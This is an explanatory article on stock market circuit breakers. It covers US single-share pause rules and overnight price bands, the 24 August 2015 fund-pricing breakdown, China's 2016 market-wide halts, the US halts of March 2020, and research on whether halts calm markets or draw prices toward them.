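| Group | Securities | Limit states a day | Pauses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 companies | 1,013 | 20.8 | 0.4 |
| Tier 2 companies, $3 and above | 4,434 | 251.2 | 30.6 |
| Tier 2 companies, below $0.75 | 268 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
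| Tier 1 funds | 1,308 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Tier 2 funds without leverage | 2,471 | 8.2 | 1.4 |

Tier 2 companies at $3 and above accounted for about 65 percent of all pauses. Among the thousand largest companies, there were roughly two pauses a week, and about one limit state in fifty led to a pause, compared with one in eight for the smaller companies. Many dealers follow a large company's shares at every moment, so someone usually buys within 15 seconds, while a small company's shares may have nobody watching them.

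Most of the increase since 2024 also came from Tier 2 companies at $3 and above, whose limit states in the middle of the day rose from 127 to 202. Tier 2 companies' average quote volatility fell by 1 percent, though the median rose by 11 percent, so more volatile trading may explain only part of the increase. In Tier 1 funds, limit states rose from one every two days to seven a day, but few of them became pauses.

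Eight in nine limit states ended without a trading halt. When the SEC made the plan permanent, it reported that two earlier analyses had found that over 90 percent of limit states ended in less than five seconds. That is too fast for people to react, so in most cases another program must have taken the offer, or the seller's own program must have withdrawn it. The 15-second wait tests whether the market can resolve the limit state without a halt, and it disrupts trading very little because trading within the band can continue.

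Graded limits do not necessarily reduce the number of full stops. On Nasdaq, Hautsch and Horvath counted 400 pauses under the stopgap rule from June 2010, and 1,113 under limit up-limit down between April 2013 and June 2014, about six times as many per month. One share averaged 107 pauses a year. The stopgap had no limit state to filter out false alarms, but its threshold was much harder to reach than the new rule's limit of 5 percent from an average price. Hautsch and Horvath think the slow-moving average made the new rule more sensitive to temporary swings.

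Bad reference prices at the start of the day also caused pauses. When a share had no trade in the opening auction, the plan originally used a starting price that could be far from the market price, which put the band in the wrong place. An amendment approved in April 2016 used the previous day's closing price instead. Hughes, an SEC economist, found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses then fell by more than 75 percent, with the largest drops in Tier 2 shares and in the first half hour. So at least three in four pauses had probably been unnecessary. The exchanges fixed this by correcting the reference price, without changing the width of the bands or the length of the pause.

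### Disputes about the width of the bands

Changing the bands' width during the day also caused trouble. Until 2019 the bands were twice as wide between 9:30 and 9:45, to allow for volatility in the first minutes of trading. When they narrowed at 9:45, some traders' quotes were left outside them. More than 21 percent of all limit states and pauses happened in the next five minutes, according to figures the exchanges gave the SEC, and some had nothing to do with volatility.

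The exchanges proposed using the normal bands from the opening, which would prevent some mistaken trades. But when they applied these narrower bands to past data, the number of stocks entering a limit state in the first 15 minutes rose from 1.3 a day to 5.5, and the number of funds from 0.5 to 1.4. They argued that this would not happen in practice because traders would adjust their quotes. The SEC accepted the change, noted that nobody could test the argument beforehand, and asked for an analysis afterwards.

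In September 2024 the SEC rejected the exchanges' 2023 proposal to move almost all exchange-traded funds into Tier 1, which would have halved the price bands of many thinly traded funds from 10 to 5 percent. The exchanges had studied trades that the narrower bands would have prevented, worth between $36.8 million and $711.1 million depending on the method. More than 60 percent of the time, prices had moved back toward their earlier level within five or ten minutes, which suggests that investors had traded at a temporarily bad price. Large fund companies supported the proposal, but opponents said it would interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading works out what a share is worth. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) explains that the exchanges had not shown that the proposal met the legal standard.

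Those funds still have 10 percent bands. For 2025, the LULD Operating Committee saw no need to recalibrate any of the daytime bands.

### What pauses do to prices and trading costs

The plan was meant to prevent small versions of the flash crash, in which a share's price moves sharply and then quickly reverses. In the SEC staff study *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017) found that large reversals of this kind were less frequent under the plan than before any single-share breakers existed. They found only "some evidence" of improvement over the stopgap breakers of 2010, and that evidence depended on the method they used.

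The exchanges had commissioned their own assessment in 2015 from James Angel, a Georgetown University professor, according to the LULD Plan's website. It found fewer cases in which exchanges cancelled six or more trades in one share on a single day. But *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), another SEC staff study, found more pauses and more cancelled trades in Tier 2 shares than under the stopgap. The SEC suggested that bad opening reference prices might explain this, since the data came from before the 2016 amendment. That is plausible for the pauses, which fell sharply after the amendment, but their fall does not show whether bad reference prices also explain the cancelled trades.

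None of these findings shows what happens to a share after a pause. Exchanges halt shares when something dramatic has happened, so, as with CME's halt in 2010, a fair test needs similar price moves without a pause. Comparisons with normal trading make the minutes after a pause look terrible. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *Nasdaq trading halts*, studied halts for company news. When trading restarted after only five minutes of quoting, volatility was more than nine times normal and the spread more than doubled. The spread is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which anyone who trades at once has to pay. Halts that lasted until the next day did not have the same aftermath.

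Hautsch and Horvath compared 1,513 Nasdaq pauses between June 2010 and June 2014 with equally sharp moves in the same shares before June 2010, when no pause rule existed. For each measure, such as the spread, they calculated how much it changed from before to after a pause, then subtracted the change around the earlier, unpaused moves. The difference should be the effect of the pause rule.

The pauses had some good effects. Traders placed more orders against the price move even before a pause began, but only when a pause rule was in force. Hautsch and Horvath think the rule protected these traders, since anyone who buys during a fall risks dealing with someone who knows more. The price implied by the waiting orders also settled soon after the pause started, and it was a useful guide to where the share traded afterwards. Because it settled so early, Hautsch and Horvath suspect that having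 a pause matters more than its length.

But volatility and trading volume were higher before the pause and for up to half an hour after it, and spreads widened. Hautsch and Horvath link the rise before the pause to the magnet effect, economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's theory that traders who expect a halt hurry to trade first and so bring it on. The final version of their study, *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019), also concludes that pauses help traders find a price during the break but do not "cool off" the market.

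Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, found nearly the opposite in Tokyo, where pauses reduced volatility, narrowed spreads and helped prices settle. They object to comparisons with an earlier period because other conditions also change, such as the number of high-frequency traders, and matching price moves by size cannot correct for that.

Their own method relies on the fact that the Tokyo Stock Exchange sets its limits in yen instead of percentages. Suppose two shares cost ¥1,000 and ¥1,400 and both have a limit ¥30 away. The first must move 3 percent to trigger a pause, but the second only 2.1 percent. After the same bad news, the second is more likely to pause, for a reason that has little to do with how badly its company is doing. Comparing many such shares isolates the effect of the pause. The sample covered the 500 most valuable companies from 2014 to 2021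 and included 77,528 pauses at the morning opening alone.

Kasahara and Yamada also tracked individual orders and found that during a pause, traders sent in orders on the opposite side at attractive prices, which pushed the price back. On 13 March 2020, during the first pandemic crash, Toyota would have opened at ¥5,850 at nine o'clock, well below its permitted range. The exchange widened the range every three minutes, buyers arrived, and the shares opened at 9:09 at ¥5,926. The benefits were largest for less frequently traded shares and smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when investors would want them most.

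Both studies may be right, because they measure different things. Hautsch and Horvath's estimate includes the change in behaviour when traders know that a pause rule exists. In Tokyo every share in the comparison was already under such a rule, so the comparison leaves out much of that change. The pauses also differ. Most of the Tokyo pauses delayed the first trade of the day, with a median length of three minutes, and ended as soon as enough opposing orders arrived. In the United States, 80 percent of the pauses in 2025 interrupted trading in the middle of the day, often in small companies, and each lasted at least five minutes.

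The Nasdaq results are more relevant to a sudden stop in the middle of trading, though the data are more than a decade old and predate the improvements to reference prices and reopening auctions. The Tokyo study has a more convincing method, and it suggests that a pause works well when it can end as soon as the imbalance has gone, instead of running for a fixed time. The Japan Exchange Group, which owns the Tokyo exchange, supplied the data and published the paper, but the method does not rely on the exchange's own judgement of its pauses.

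### Overnight trading without automatic pauses

In 2026 the exchanges had to design limits for hours when hardly anyone trades. Several planned to open between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., when only private trading venues had previously been open. On 27 May they proposed overnight price bands as an amendment to the plan. The SEC received no public comments and approved the amendment on 5 August, according to its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). It had also recently approved longer hours for the data processors, according to the SIP Operating Committees' *SIPs Receive SEC Approval for Extended Trading Hours Initiative* (2026).

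As of 5 December 2026, the overnight rules had been approved and were due to start at 9 p.m. the next day, together with the first overnight session on NYSE Arca, as Bureaucracy Times reported in *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026).

The overnight bands are fixed. The listing exchange takes two prices, the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and sets the lower band 20 percent below the lower price and the upper band 20 percent above the higher one. If a share closes at $25.00 and the last such trade is at $26.00, it may trade between $20.00 and $31.20 overnight. Using two prices leaves room for news that comes out after the close.

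Each band must also be at least $3.00 from its reference price for a share that closes at $1.00 or more, and at least $1.00 for a cheaper share. This minimum keeps the bands for cheap shares from shrinking to a few cents, but it lets a $10 share trade between $7 and $13, a range of 30 percent in each direction. A share at $3 or less effectively has no floor, because its lower band is at zero or below. Relative to their number, companies with the cheapest shares also have the most trading pauses during the day.

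At night, venues must prevent trades and displayed prices outside the band, but a price at the edge of the band does not start a countdown or trigger an automatic pause. If orders keep arriving outside the band, or the band otherwise keeps the price from adjusting, the listing exchange may choose to halt the share. Venues then reject all orders in the share, and it does not trade again until the night session ends at 4 a.m.

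In the SEC's notice of the proposal, the exchanges said they expected too few orders at night for an efficient reopening auction and had no other restart method they trusted. They preferred to leave a share halted until more people were trading. A share halted at 10 p.m. therefore stays halted until 4 a.m. It then trades without a price band under the plan until 9:30 a.m., because companies often publish results early in the morning and the exchanges want prices to react freely.

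The exchanges expect the bands to have very little effect. They examined trading on Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue that already rejects orders more than 20 percent from a fixed price. The data didn't include rejected orders, so they counted shares that had reached 18 percent, close to the limit. On an average night these were no S&P 500 companies, 0.6 funds and 0.4 other shares, accounting for less than 0.1 percent of trading volume. The estimate comes from a small market with its own limits, so it is weak evidence of what would happen on a night when a crisis breaks out abroad and large numbers of orders arrive from around the world.

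Kevin Tyrrell, the New York Stock Exchange's chief product officer, said the limits could be improved once trading began, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). The exchanges plan to study the first months of trading and propose a second version in time for the last quarter of 2027. They expect its bands to move with the market, much like those in the daytime rules, and the bands may be narrower than 20%.

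## 24 August 2015: more than a thousand pauses and a difficult restart

The first market-wide sell-off since the pauses for single shares took effect, a little over two years earlier, came on Monday 24 August 2015. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a review for the New York Stock Exchange, counted 1,278 pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Most came in the first hour. Exchange-traded funds accounted for 1,061 of the pauses, though they made up only about one in five listed securities.

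Markets abroad had already fallen, and the E-mini hit its 5 percent limit and stopped trading from 9:25 until the stock market opened at 9:30. SPY, the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2 percent below Friday's close. It was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 and back above its opening price by 9:40. These figures come from an SEC staff research note of December 2015, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the note's summary. Some other funds that held the same companies as SPY took an hour to recover.

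### Why funds fell further than the shares they held

A fund normally costs about as much as the shares it holds because dealers can profit from any difference. If the fund trades at $95 and the shares it holds are worth $96, a dealer buys the fund, sells the shares and keeps about a dollar. To do this, the dealer has to know what the shares are worth and be able to sell them.

On 24 August many of the shares had no opening price. The New York Stock Exchange lets its market makers delay a share's opening auction when orders are badly out of balance. On an average day in 2015, 98 percent of its shares were open by 9:35. That morning only 54 percent were open by 9:40, and 71 percent by 9:45. To save time, the exchange had also waived a rule that makes market makers announce likely opening prices. BlackRock, the world's biggest asset manager, argued in an October 2015 paper (reproduced in part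 by Hedge Fund Alpha) that the waiver left dealers with even less information. There were also 217 pauses in individual companies' shares, and each left a gap in the prices dealers needed.

Late openings cannot explain everything, though. QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, holds no shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so all the shares it holds opened at 9:30. Yet *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that the SEC's staff found QQQ had as big a discount to the value of its holdings as IVV, a large S&P 500 fund.

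Like most funds, QQQ had too many sellers and too few buyers. In the first half hour, market orders for funds on NYSE Arca, which lists most US funds, produced 7.7 times as much trading as in July. Many of these orders had probably started as investors' stop orders. Meanwhile, traders were offering to buy or sell more than 90 percent fewer fund shares than normal near the market price.

Many dealers told the exchange that they had wanted to buy more. Some of their programs had probably shut down because the gap between the prices of funds and shares was so large that it looked like a data error. Restrictions on short selling had taken effect in more than 2,000 securities, which made it harder to offset a fund purchase by selling the underlying shares. Dealers also feared, as in 2010, that exchanges would cancel their purchases and let their sales stand, although the exchanges cancelled very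 few trades. Others worried that the S&P 500 would fall 7 percent and halt the whole market while they still held what they had just bought.

That halt never happened, probably because of the late openings. The index's publisher takes each share's price from the exchange that lists it, so it used Friday's close for shares that had not opened. The published index fell only 5.2 percent. At the prices people were paying across all exchanges, the shares in SPY were down 8 percent, which would have been enough to stop the whole market for 15 minutes.

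### Three minutes of trading in the first hour

*The ETF Stress Test of August 24, 2015*, a comment letter to the SEC from critics of exchange-traded funds, gives IVV's prices through two pauses. The fund had closed on Friday at $198.81 and opened on Monday at $188.51. In its second minute of trading it fell by $20.43, which led to a five-minute pause. Trading resumed at 9:36 at $163.57, and the price fell to about $148 before rising to $179.93 by 9:38, when the second pause began.

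Before 9:45, the price bands let the fund trade within 10 percent of its reference price of $163.57, or between $147.21 and $179.93. The fund's low for the day was $147.21, the bottom of that band. It rose from there to the top within two minutes, so the second pause interrupted a recovery. The shares the fund held were probably worth more than $180 the whole time.

RSP, a $10 billion fund that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts, had a much longer morning. The letter lists these pauses:

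| Pause | Began | Trading restarted | Trading time before the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:30:25 | 9:36:00 | 25 seconds |
| 2 | 9:36:15 | 9:42:00 | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 9:42:15 | 9:48:00 | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 9:48:15 | 9:54:00 | 15 seconds |
| 5 | 9:54:34 | 10:00:00 | 34 seconds |
| 6 | 10:00:15 | 10:06:00 | 15 seconds |
| 7 | 10:06:15 | 10:12:00 | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 10:12:15 | 10:18:00 | 15 seconds |
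| 9 | 10:18:16 | 10:24:00 | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 10:24:15 | 10:30:00 | 15 seconds |

RSP traded for three minutes in its first hour. After most restarts, trading lasted 15 seconds, the length of the countdown that runs when a price is stuck at the edge of its band, so the price must have been stuck there almost as soon as trading restarted.

RSP fell to a low of $43.77, 43 percent below its Friday price. According to the letter, the fund's index fell only 4 percent, but that figure is probably too low because this index, too, likely used Friday's prices for shares that had not yet opened. By the letter's count, 317 funds paused that day, 216 of them more than once. One, which its operator advertised as a low-volatility fund, paused 11 times.

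### Why the restarts failed

NYSE Arca restarted trading in its funds with an auction but limited how far the auction price could be from the last trade. Such a limit protects investors from mistyped orders and brief shortages of buyers, but after a large fall it also prevents the price from returning to normal in one step.

Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $95 per fund share, and trading pauses after a sale at $80. During the pause, buyers send many orders at up to $94. If the auction price can be at most 3 percent from the last trade, trading restarts at $82.40, and most of the buy orders remain unfilled because few people want to sell so cheaply. The new upper band is 5 percent higher, at $86.52. The waiting buyers immediately push the price up to that band, too few people sell to them within 15 seconds, and another pause begins. The fund needs at least two more pauses to get back to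 its proper price.

SEC staff found that Arca's reopening prices were less scattered than those on other exchanges, but that its auctions "left many unexecuted order imbalances", according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Over 60 percent of the day's pauses came when prices were rising. Arca had 999 pauses in 302 securities, so 697 were repeats.

The bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes, which also made recovery harder. A fund could fall 10 percent before it paused during that period, but afterwards it could rise only 5 percent before it paused again. Fifty pauses began at 9:45, when the bands narrowed.

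Other bands were in the wrong place because their opening reference prices were bad. NYSE's *Volatility Mechanisms* explains that if a security had no opening trade, its first reference price was the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. For example, a thinly traded fund worth $50 might have a bid of $20 and an offer of $60. Its reference price would be $40, and even a 20 percent band would end at $48, so nobody could pay what the fund was worth.

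According to BlackRock, dealers also had to switch their automated pricing back on by hand after a pause, and many firms did not have enough staff to do this so many times. A person may be able to look into one fund during a five-minute pause, but not three hundred.

### The case that the pauses helped

In a commentary on its website, the Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, said the limit rules "did work" but called the reopening of trading "quite a different story". Wilson and colleagues thought the pauses had probably dampened volatility somewhat. BlackRock thought they had curbed the falls and then delayed the recovery. None of them was neutral, since the New York exchange's parent company also ran Arca, and fund companies would rather blame trading rules than their funds.

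But the argument is plausible, because market sell orders cannot push prices down through an empty order book during a pause. In 2010 some securities traded at a cent, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. In 2015 the worst-hit funds in the comment letter lost about half their price, and nearly all trades stood. This comparison suggests that the pauses helped, although other rules had also changed since 2010 and the two crashes had different causes.

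QQQ is a possible counterexample. It fell 17 percent without pausing, and its large discount was gone by 9:37, while RSP's pauses continued for most of another hour. But dealers follow QQQ far more closely than RSP, so they would have returned to it sooner anyway. Without pauses, RSP might have recovered in ten minutes, or it might have fallen well below $43.77 first.

The pauses probably prevented some terrible trades, but the restarts kept many prices wrong for much longer than the panic lasted. The comment letter suggested that a security that pauses repeatedly should stay halted until regulators find out why. That would have spared investors the repeated restarts, but it would also have kept them from selling funds when the shares they held were trading normally.

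### Repairing the restart

A halt's usefulness depends on how well trading restarts, and most of the fixes dealt with the restart. Arca first widened its auction limits. The exchanges with automated reopening auctions together designed a new procedure, which the SEC approved in January 2017 and described in Federal Register (2017).

The $25.00 share from the earlier example paused at its lower band of $23.75. The auction may now set any price from $22.56, about 5 percent below the lower band, up to the old upper band of $26.25. The range extends further above $23.75 than below it so that a share that fell for no good reason can recover in one step.

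If the orders would produce a price of $21.00 after five minutes, the exchange extends the pause by another five instead of holding the auction, and lowers the bottom of the range to about $21.37. That is still above $21.00, so after ten minutes it extends the pause again and lowers the bottom to about $20.18. The auction can now take place as soon as the orders balance, without waiting for the five minutes to end. The exchange can repeat these extensions as often as needed. The US procedure is now closer to the one in Tokyo.

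Other exchanges used to be able to resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not reopened. Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) ended this, except after technical faults. Exchanges must also have price bands in place before they restart. On 24 August, 4,059 trades took place outside the bands, typically in the milliseconds before new bands arrived. Traders can no longer ask to cancel trades made in a reopening auction, which removes one reason for dealers to stay away.

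The exchanges had already switched in 2016 from the midpoint to the previous day's close. If nobody has traded a share by 9:35, the first trade after that becomes the reference price, according to the LULD Operating Committee.

The 2016 change replaced some of the pauses with a milder problem. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) reports that securities without an opening trade became less likely to pause and more likely to spend at least five minutes in a straddle state, in which a quote is outside the band and nobody can trade against it.

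Bloomberg's *BlackRock calls for halting stock market* (2015) reported that BlackRock also wanted to halt the whole market automatically whenever a set number of shares had stopped trading. This would have covered a morning like 24 August, when the index was out of date because so many shares were not trading. Wilson and colleagues thought the idea worth studying but warned that restarting the whole market has its own difficulties. The thresholds for halting the whole market still depend on the S&P 500 index.

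### Evidence from 2020 and 2025

There is little evidence from March 2020. During the pandemic sell-off, Reuters' *Investors eye cracks in $4.4 trillion U.S. ETF market* reported that funds had so far "mostly functioned as intended". Whole-market halts also interrupted trading that month, making the single-share rules hard to judge. *Twenty-Third Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (Jarkowski, 2023), the exchanges' rejected proposal for narrower fund price bands, used data from late 2019 to mid-2021, so some of the temporarily bad fund prices it identified may be from March 2020.

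Funds paused far less often in 2025. The LULD Operating Committee's daily averages add up to fewer than two fund pauses a day, or roughly 450 for the whole year, which included the tariff sell-off in April. There were 1,061 on 24 August 2015 alone, and there are now about two and a half times as many funds. The totals don't show how much of the improvement came from the new auctions, because the exchanges had also corrected the reference prices and stopped doubling the bands at the opening. The April sell-off also may not have brought the same rush of market orders in the first minutes of trading.

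## Whole-market halts in China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45 percent between June and August 2015. The country's securities regulator responded with a circuit breaker for the whole market. It consulted the public in September, announced the rule on 4 December, brought it into force on 1 January 2016, and withdrew it after four trading days.

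The US circuit breaker halted the whole market four times in March 2020, and the exchanges that reviewed those halts wanted to keep the rule unchanged. China's rule was similar as written, and much of the difference in their results probably comes from the numbers each rule used.

### Four trading days in China

Under the Chinese rule, a 5 percent move in the CSI 300 from its previous close, in either direction, halted trading in shares and index futures for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the rest of the day. The market trades from 9:30 to 11:30 a.m. and from 1:00 to 3:00 p.m. The trigger times below come from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues.

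| Date | Time in China | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | The index is down 5 percent and trading halts |
| | about 1:27 p.m. | Trading restarts |
| | 1:33 p.m. | The index is down 7 percent and the market closes for the day |
| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | The index is down 5 percent and trading halts |
| | about 9:57 a.m. | Trading restarts |
| | 9:58 a.m. | The index is down 7 percent and the market closes for the day |

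On 4 January, the first day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent over the morning session and the first 12 minutes of the afternoon, then another 2 percent in less than seven minutes after trading restarted. On 7 January the market traded for less than 15 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January, after Chinese shares had lost more than 10 percent of their value in four days.

Many commentators blamed the circuit breaker. Jian and colleagues tend to agree, partly because they see no major economic news in those four days. The absence of major news is debatable, since China's central bank was letting the yuan weaken that week, which worried investors. But it is hard to think of news that would explain a 2 percent fall in the first minute or so after trading restarted.

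### Four halts in ten days in March 2020

The flash crash did not trigger the US market-wide halts, and the exchanges afterwards lowered the thresholds to falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500 and shortened the halts. A fall of 7 or 13 percent now stops all trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. Each of these two halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

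One of the two data processors calculates the three index levels before the market opens and sends them to its subscribers. From 9:30 it checks the index every second. When the index crosses a level, the processors send an alert, and each listing exchange halts its own shares.

Nobody had seen these thresholds work on a real day until the pandemic. The exchanges then reviewed the four halts at the SEC's request, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). All the percentages here are falls in the S&P 500 from the previous close:

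| Date | Time of the 7 percent fall | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

Oil prices collapsed overnight before the halt on 9 March, and the E-mini fell 5 percent, the most CME's overnight limit allowed. After trading resumed, the S&P 500 recovered to 5.5 percent below Friday's close, but it lost those gains by the end of the day. On 12 March, after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic, the index again rose for a while when trading resumed and then fell further than before.

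The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero on Sunday 15 March, but the E-mini hit its limit again that night. The next morning, the S&P 500 was down 7 percent one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had held their opening auctions. Trading restarted at lower prices after the halt, and the market recovered somewhat during the day. It fell again in the last 35 minutes, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August.

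Only the halt of 18 March came in the middle of the day. The index rose after the opening, then began to fall at about 10:45. It kept falling after trading resumed but regained almost half of its losses by the close.

The halts themselves worked well. The exchanges stopped more than 9,000 securities on time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Futures were a weak point, because CME did not receive the processors' alerts. Its staff heard the news on a conference call with the other exchanges and then halted the futures by hand. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts traded. CME has since agreed to restart its index futures five minutes before shares, so that share traders can use the futures price as a guide.

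The Working Group also found some evidence that the changes made after 24 August 2015 helped. Funds whose reopening auctions could be extended, with wider price limits at each extension, were less likely to pause again within half an hour than funds without such auctions. The two groups of funds were listed on different exchanges, so they may also have differed in other ways.

The Working Group's view that the halts calmed the market is less certain. Its main evidence is that quotes fluctuated less after trading resumed, and soon moved no more than on other turbulent days that spring. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and quotes usually settle during the first hour anyway. A fair test would need equally bad mornings without a halt, and there were none, because the market had not fallen 7 percent on any other day since 2013.

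### Why a halt might bring buyers back

The economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein gave the best-known theoretical argument for halts in 1991. In a crash, people who would buy at the current price cannot be sure what price they will pay, or whether the sellers know something they don't. So they wait, and the sellers find nobody to trade with. A halt gives buyers time to find out what is happening and how many orders are waiting, so that they can return to the market.

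Investors may also sell only because they expect others to sell, just as depositors empty a sound bank because they fear that other depositors will get there first. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) call circuit breakers the standard tool against such runs but say that researchers still understand them poorly. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the designers of circuit breakers in the 1980s expected a time-out only to keep prices from overshooting, not to change their direction.

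These arguments are about what happens once trading has stopped. The main argument against halts concerns the minutes before.

### Why the prospect of a halt might make people sell

Suppose a pension fund has to sell 10,000 shares today to pay its members. Normally it would sell half now and half this afternoon to avoid pushing the price down. But if the market is close to the threshold for a halt, there may be no trading this afternoon, so the fund sells all 10,000 now. The price falls further, and a halt becomes more likely. This is the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam (1994) worked out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Selling early is sensible under the rule, even if the fund isn't panicking and has learned nothing new about the shares.

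Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached a similar result from a different starting point, which is that some investors hold shares with borrowed money. Their model has two groups, optimists and pessimists, who disagree about how fast the value of the market will grow. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the two groups think the market is worth, weighted by their wealth:

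price = 1 / (w/A + (1 − w)/B)

Here w is the fraction of all wealth that the optimists own, A is their valuation and B is the pessimists'. If the optimists own 90 percent of the wealth and value a share at $100, and the pessimists value it at $98, the price is about $99.80.

A circuit breaker that closes the market until the end of the day changes this as follows:

1. While the market is calm, the optimists borrow from the pessimists and buy more shares than they could pay for with their own money.
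2. When the market closes, nobody can sell. If prices then fall far enough, an investor with borrowed money loses everything he has and still owes more. The optimists can't accept that risk, so they must have paid off their loans by the moment trading stops.
3. To pay off their loans they have to sell shares, and only the pessimists can buy them. At the threshold the price therefore has to be one that the pessimists will accept, $98 in the example, even though they own only a tenth of the wealth.
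4. The optimists see this coming and begin to sell before the market reaches the threshold. Any bad news now lowers the price twice, once because the market is worth less and again because the halt is closer.
5. Larger price moves make it more likely that the market will reach the threshold.

Chen and colleagues estimated the size of these effects by assuming a 5 percent threshold and news that moves the market's underlying value by about 3 percent a day. Without a circuit breaker, the volatility of the share price was never much above 3.2 percent. With one, volatility near the threshold reached 6 percent a quarter of the way through the trading day, and the price was up to 1.2 percent lower than without one. Three quarters of the way through the day, volatility reached only 4.5 percent, and the price was at most 0.3 percent lower.

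The effect weakens as the day goes on because an afternoon halt locks investors in for less time. A 15-minute halt should therefore do much less harm than closing the market until the next morning. This matters when applying the model to the United States, where the 7 and 13 percent thresholds trigger only short halts.

One odd result is that a circuit breaker raises volatility most when there are few pessimists. The normal price is then close to the optimists' valuation, so it has further to fall. If the optimists can own the whole market without borrowing, the circuit breaker can instead raise the price and lower volatility.

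The model cannot be used to judge whether halts are good overall. Its traders are all fully informed and none of them panic, so the problems that Greenwald and Stein wanted a halt to solve never arise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the model as a way to measure the harm halts do. Their circuit breaker does have one benefit, which is that it makes days with price swings of more than 6 percent rarer, but it also makes days with swings of 4.5 to 6 percent more common.

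### Tests in China

Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in Chinese index futures. Their data covered 624 minutes from the four days the circuit breaker was in force, ending at the first halt on each of the two days when trading halted. For each minute, they measured how far the CSI 300 was from the 5 percent threshold. They then tested whether being closer to the threshold made the next minute more likely to bring a fall in the futures price, higher volatility, or a price jump, meaning a sudden move too large for ordinary volatility to explain.

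Distance from the threshold made no difference to the first two. Even when the index was within 1 percentage point of the threshold, the futures price was about as likely to rise as to fall. But jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold. In CSI 300 futures, each percentage point closer raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent. Trading volume also rose near the threshold, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices hardly changed. That fits Subrahmanyam's theory, in which people hurry to trade.

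To check whether jumps are simply common in any steep fall, Jian and colleagues repeated the test for 19 to 26 June 2015, when China had no circuit breaker and the index fell more than 5 percent on two days. The distance to an imaginary threshold had no statistically significant effect on jumps.

The test is a good idea, but the evidence is thin. CSI 300 futures had only ten jumps in the 624 minutes, and the equation used 15 variables to explain them, so one or two jumps at a different time could have changed the result. The estimated effect for June 2015 was in the same direction and almost half as large, so the true effect may not differ between the two periods. In futures on another index, the SSE 50, the effect on jumps was not significant even with the circuit breaker in force, though the effect on downward jumps alone was borderline.

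The test also leaves out the minutes when the market was down between 5 and 7 percent, because Jian and colleagues dropped everything after the first halt on each day. They had a sound statistical reason, since those minutes could only occur after a halt. But Chinese prices fell fastest during those minutes, and investors had the most reason to fear being locked in.

### Tests in the United States

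The Working Group rejected the magnet effect for the 7 and 13 percent thresholds. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 percent but reversed before reaching 7 percent. On 16 March it fell 12.18 percent and reversed before reaching 13 percent. On the other three days with halts, the index kept falling after trading restarted and stopped at levels unrelated to either threshold. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold because the market has never come near it.

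This evidence is weak, though the conclusion it suggests is plausible. A magnet effect only makes a halt more likely, so a few days on which the index turned back can't rule it out. On 16 March the index reached the 7 percent threshold in one second, so nobody had time to rush to sell. Since the 13 percent threshold triggers a halt of only 15 minutes, investors had little reason to rush to sell as the index approached it.

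The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents exchanges and clearinghouses, studied the same four halts using detailed trade and quote records. Its researchers found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. After the restarts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The federation's members run circuit breakers, so they have an interest in the findings, but the trading records provide more direct evidence than the daily lows.

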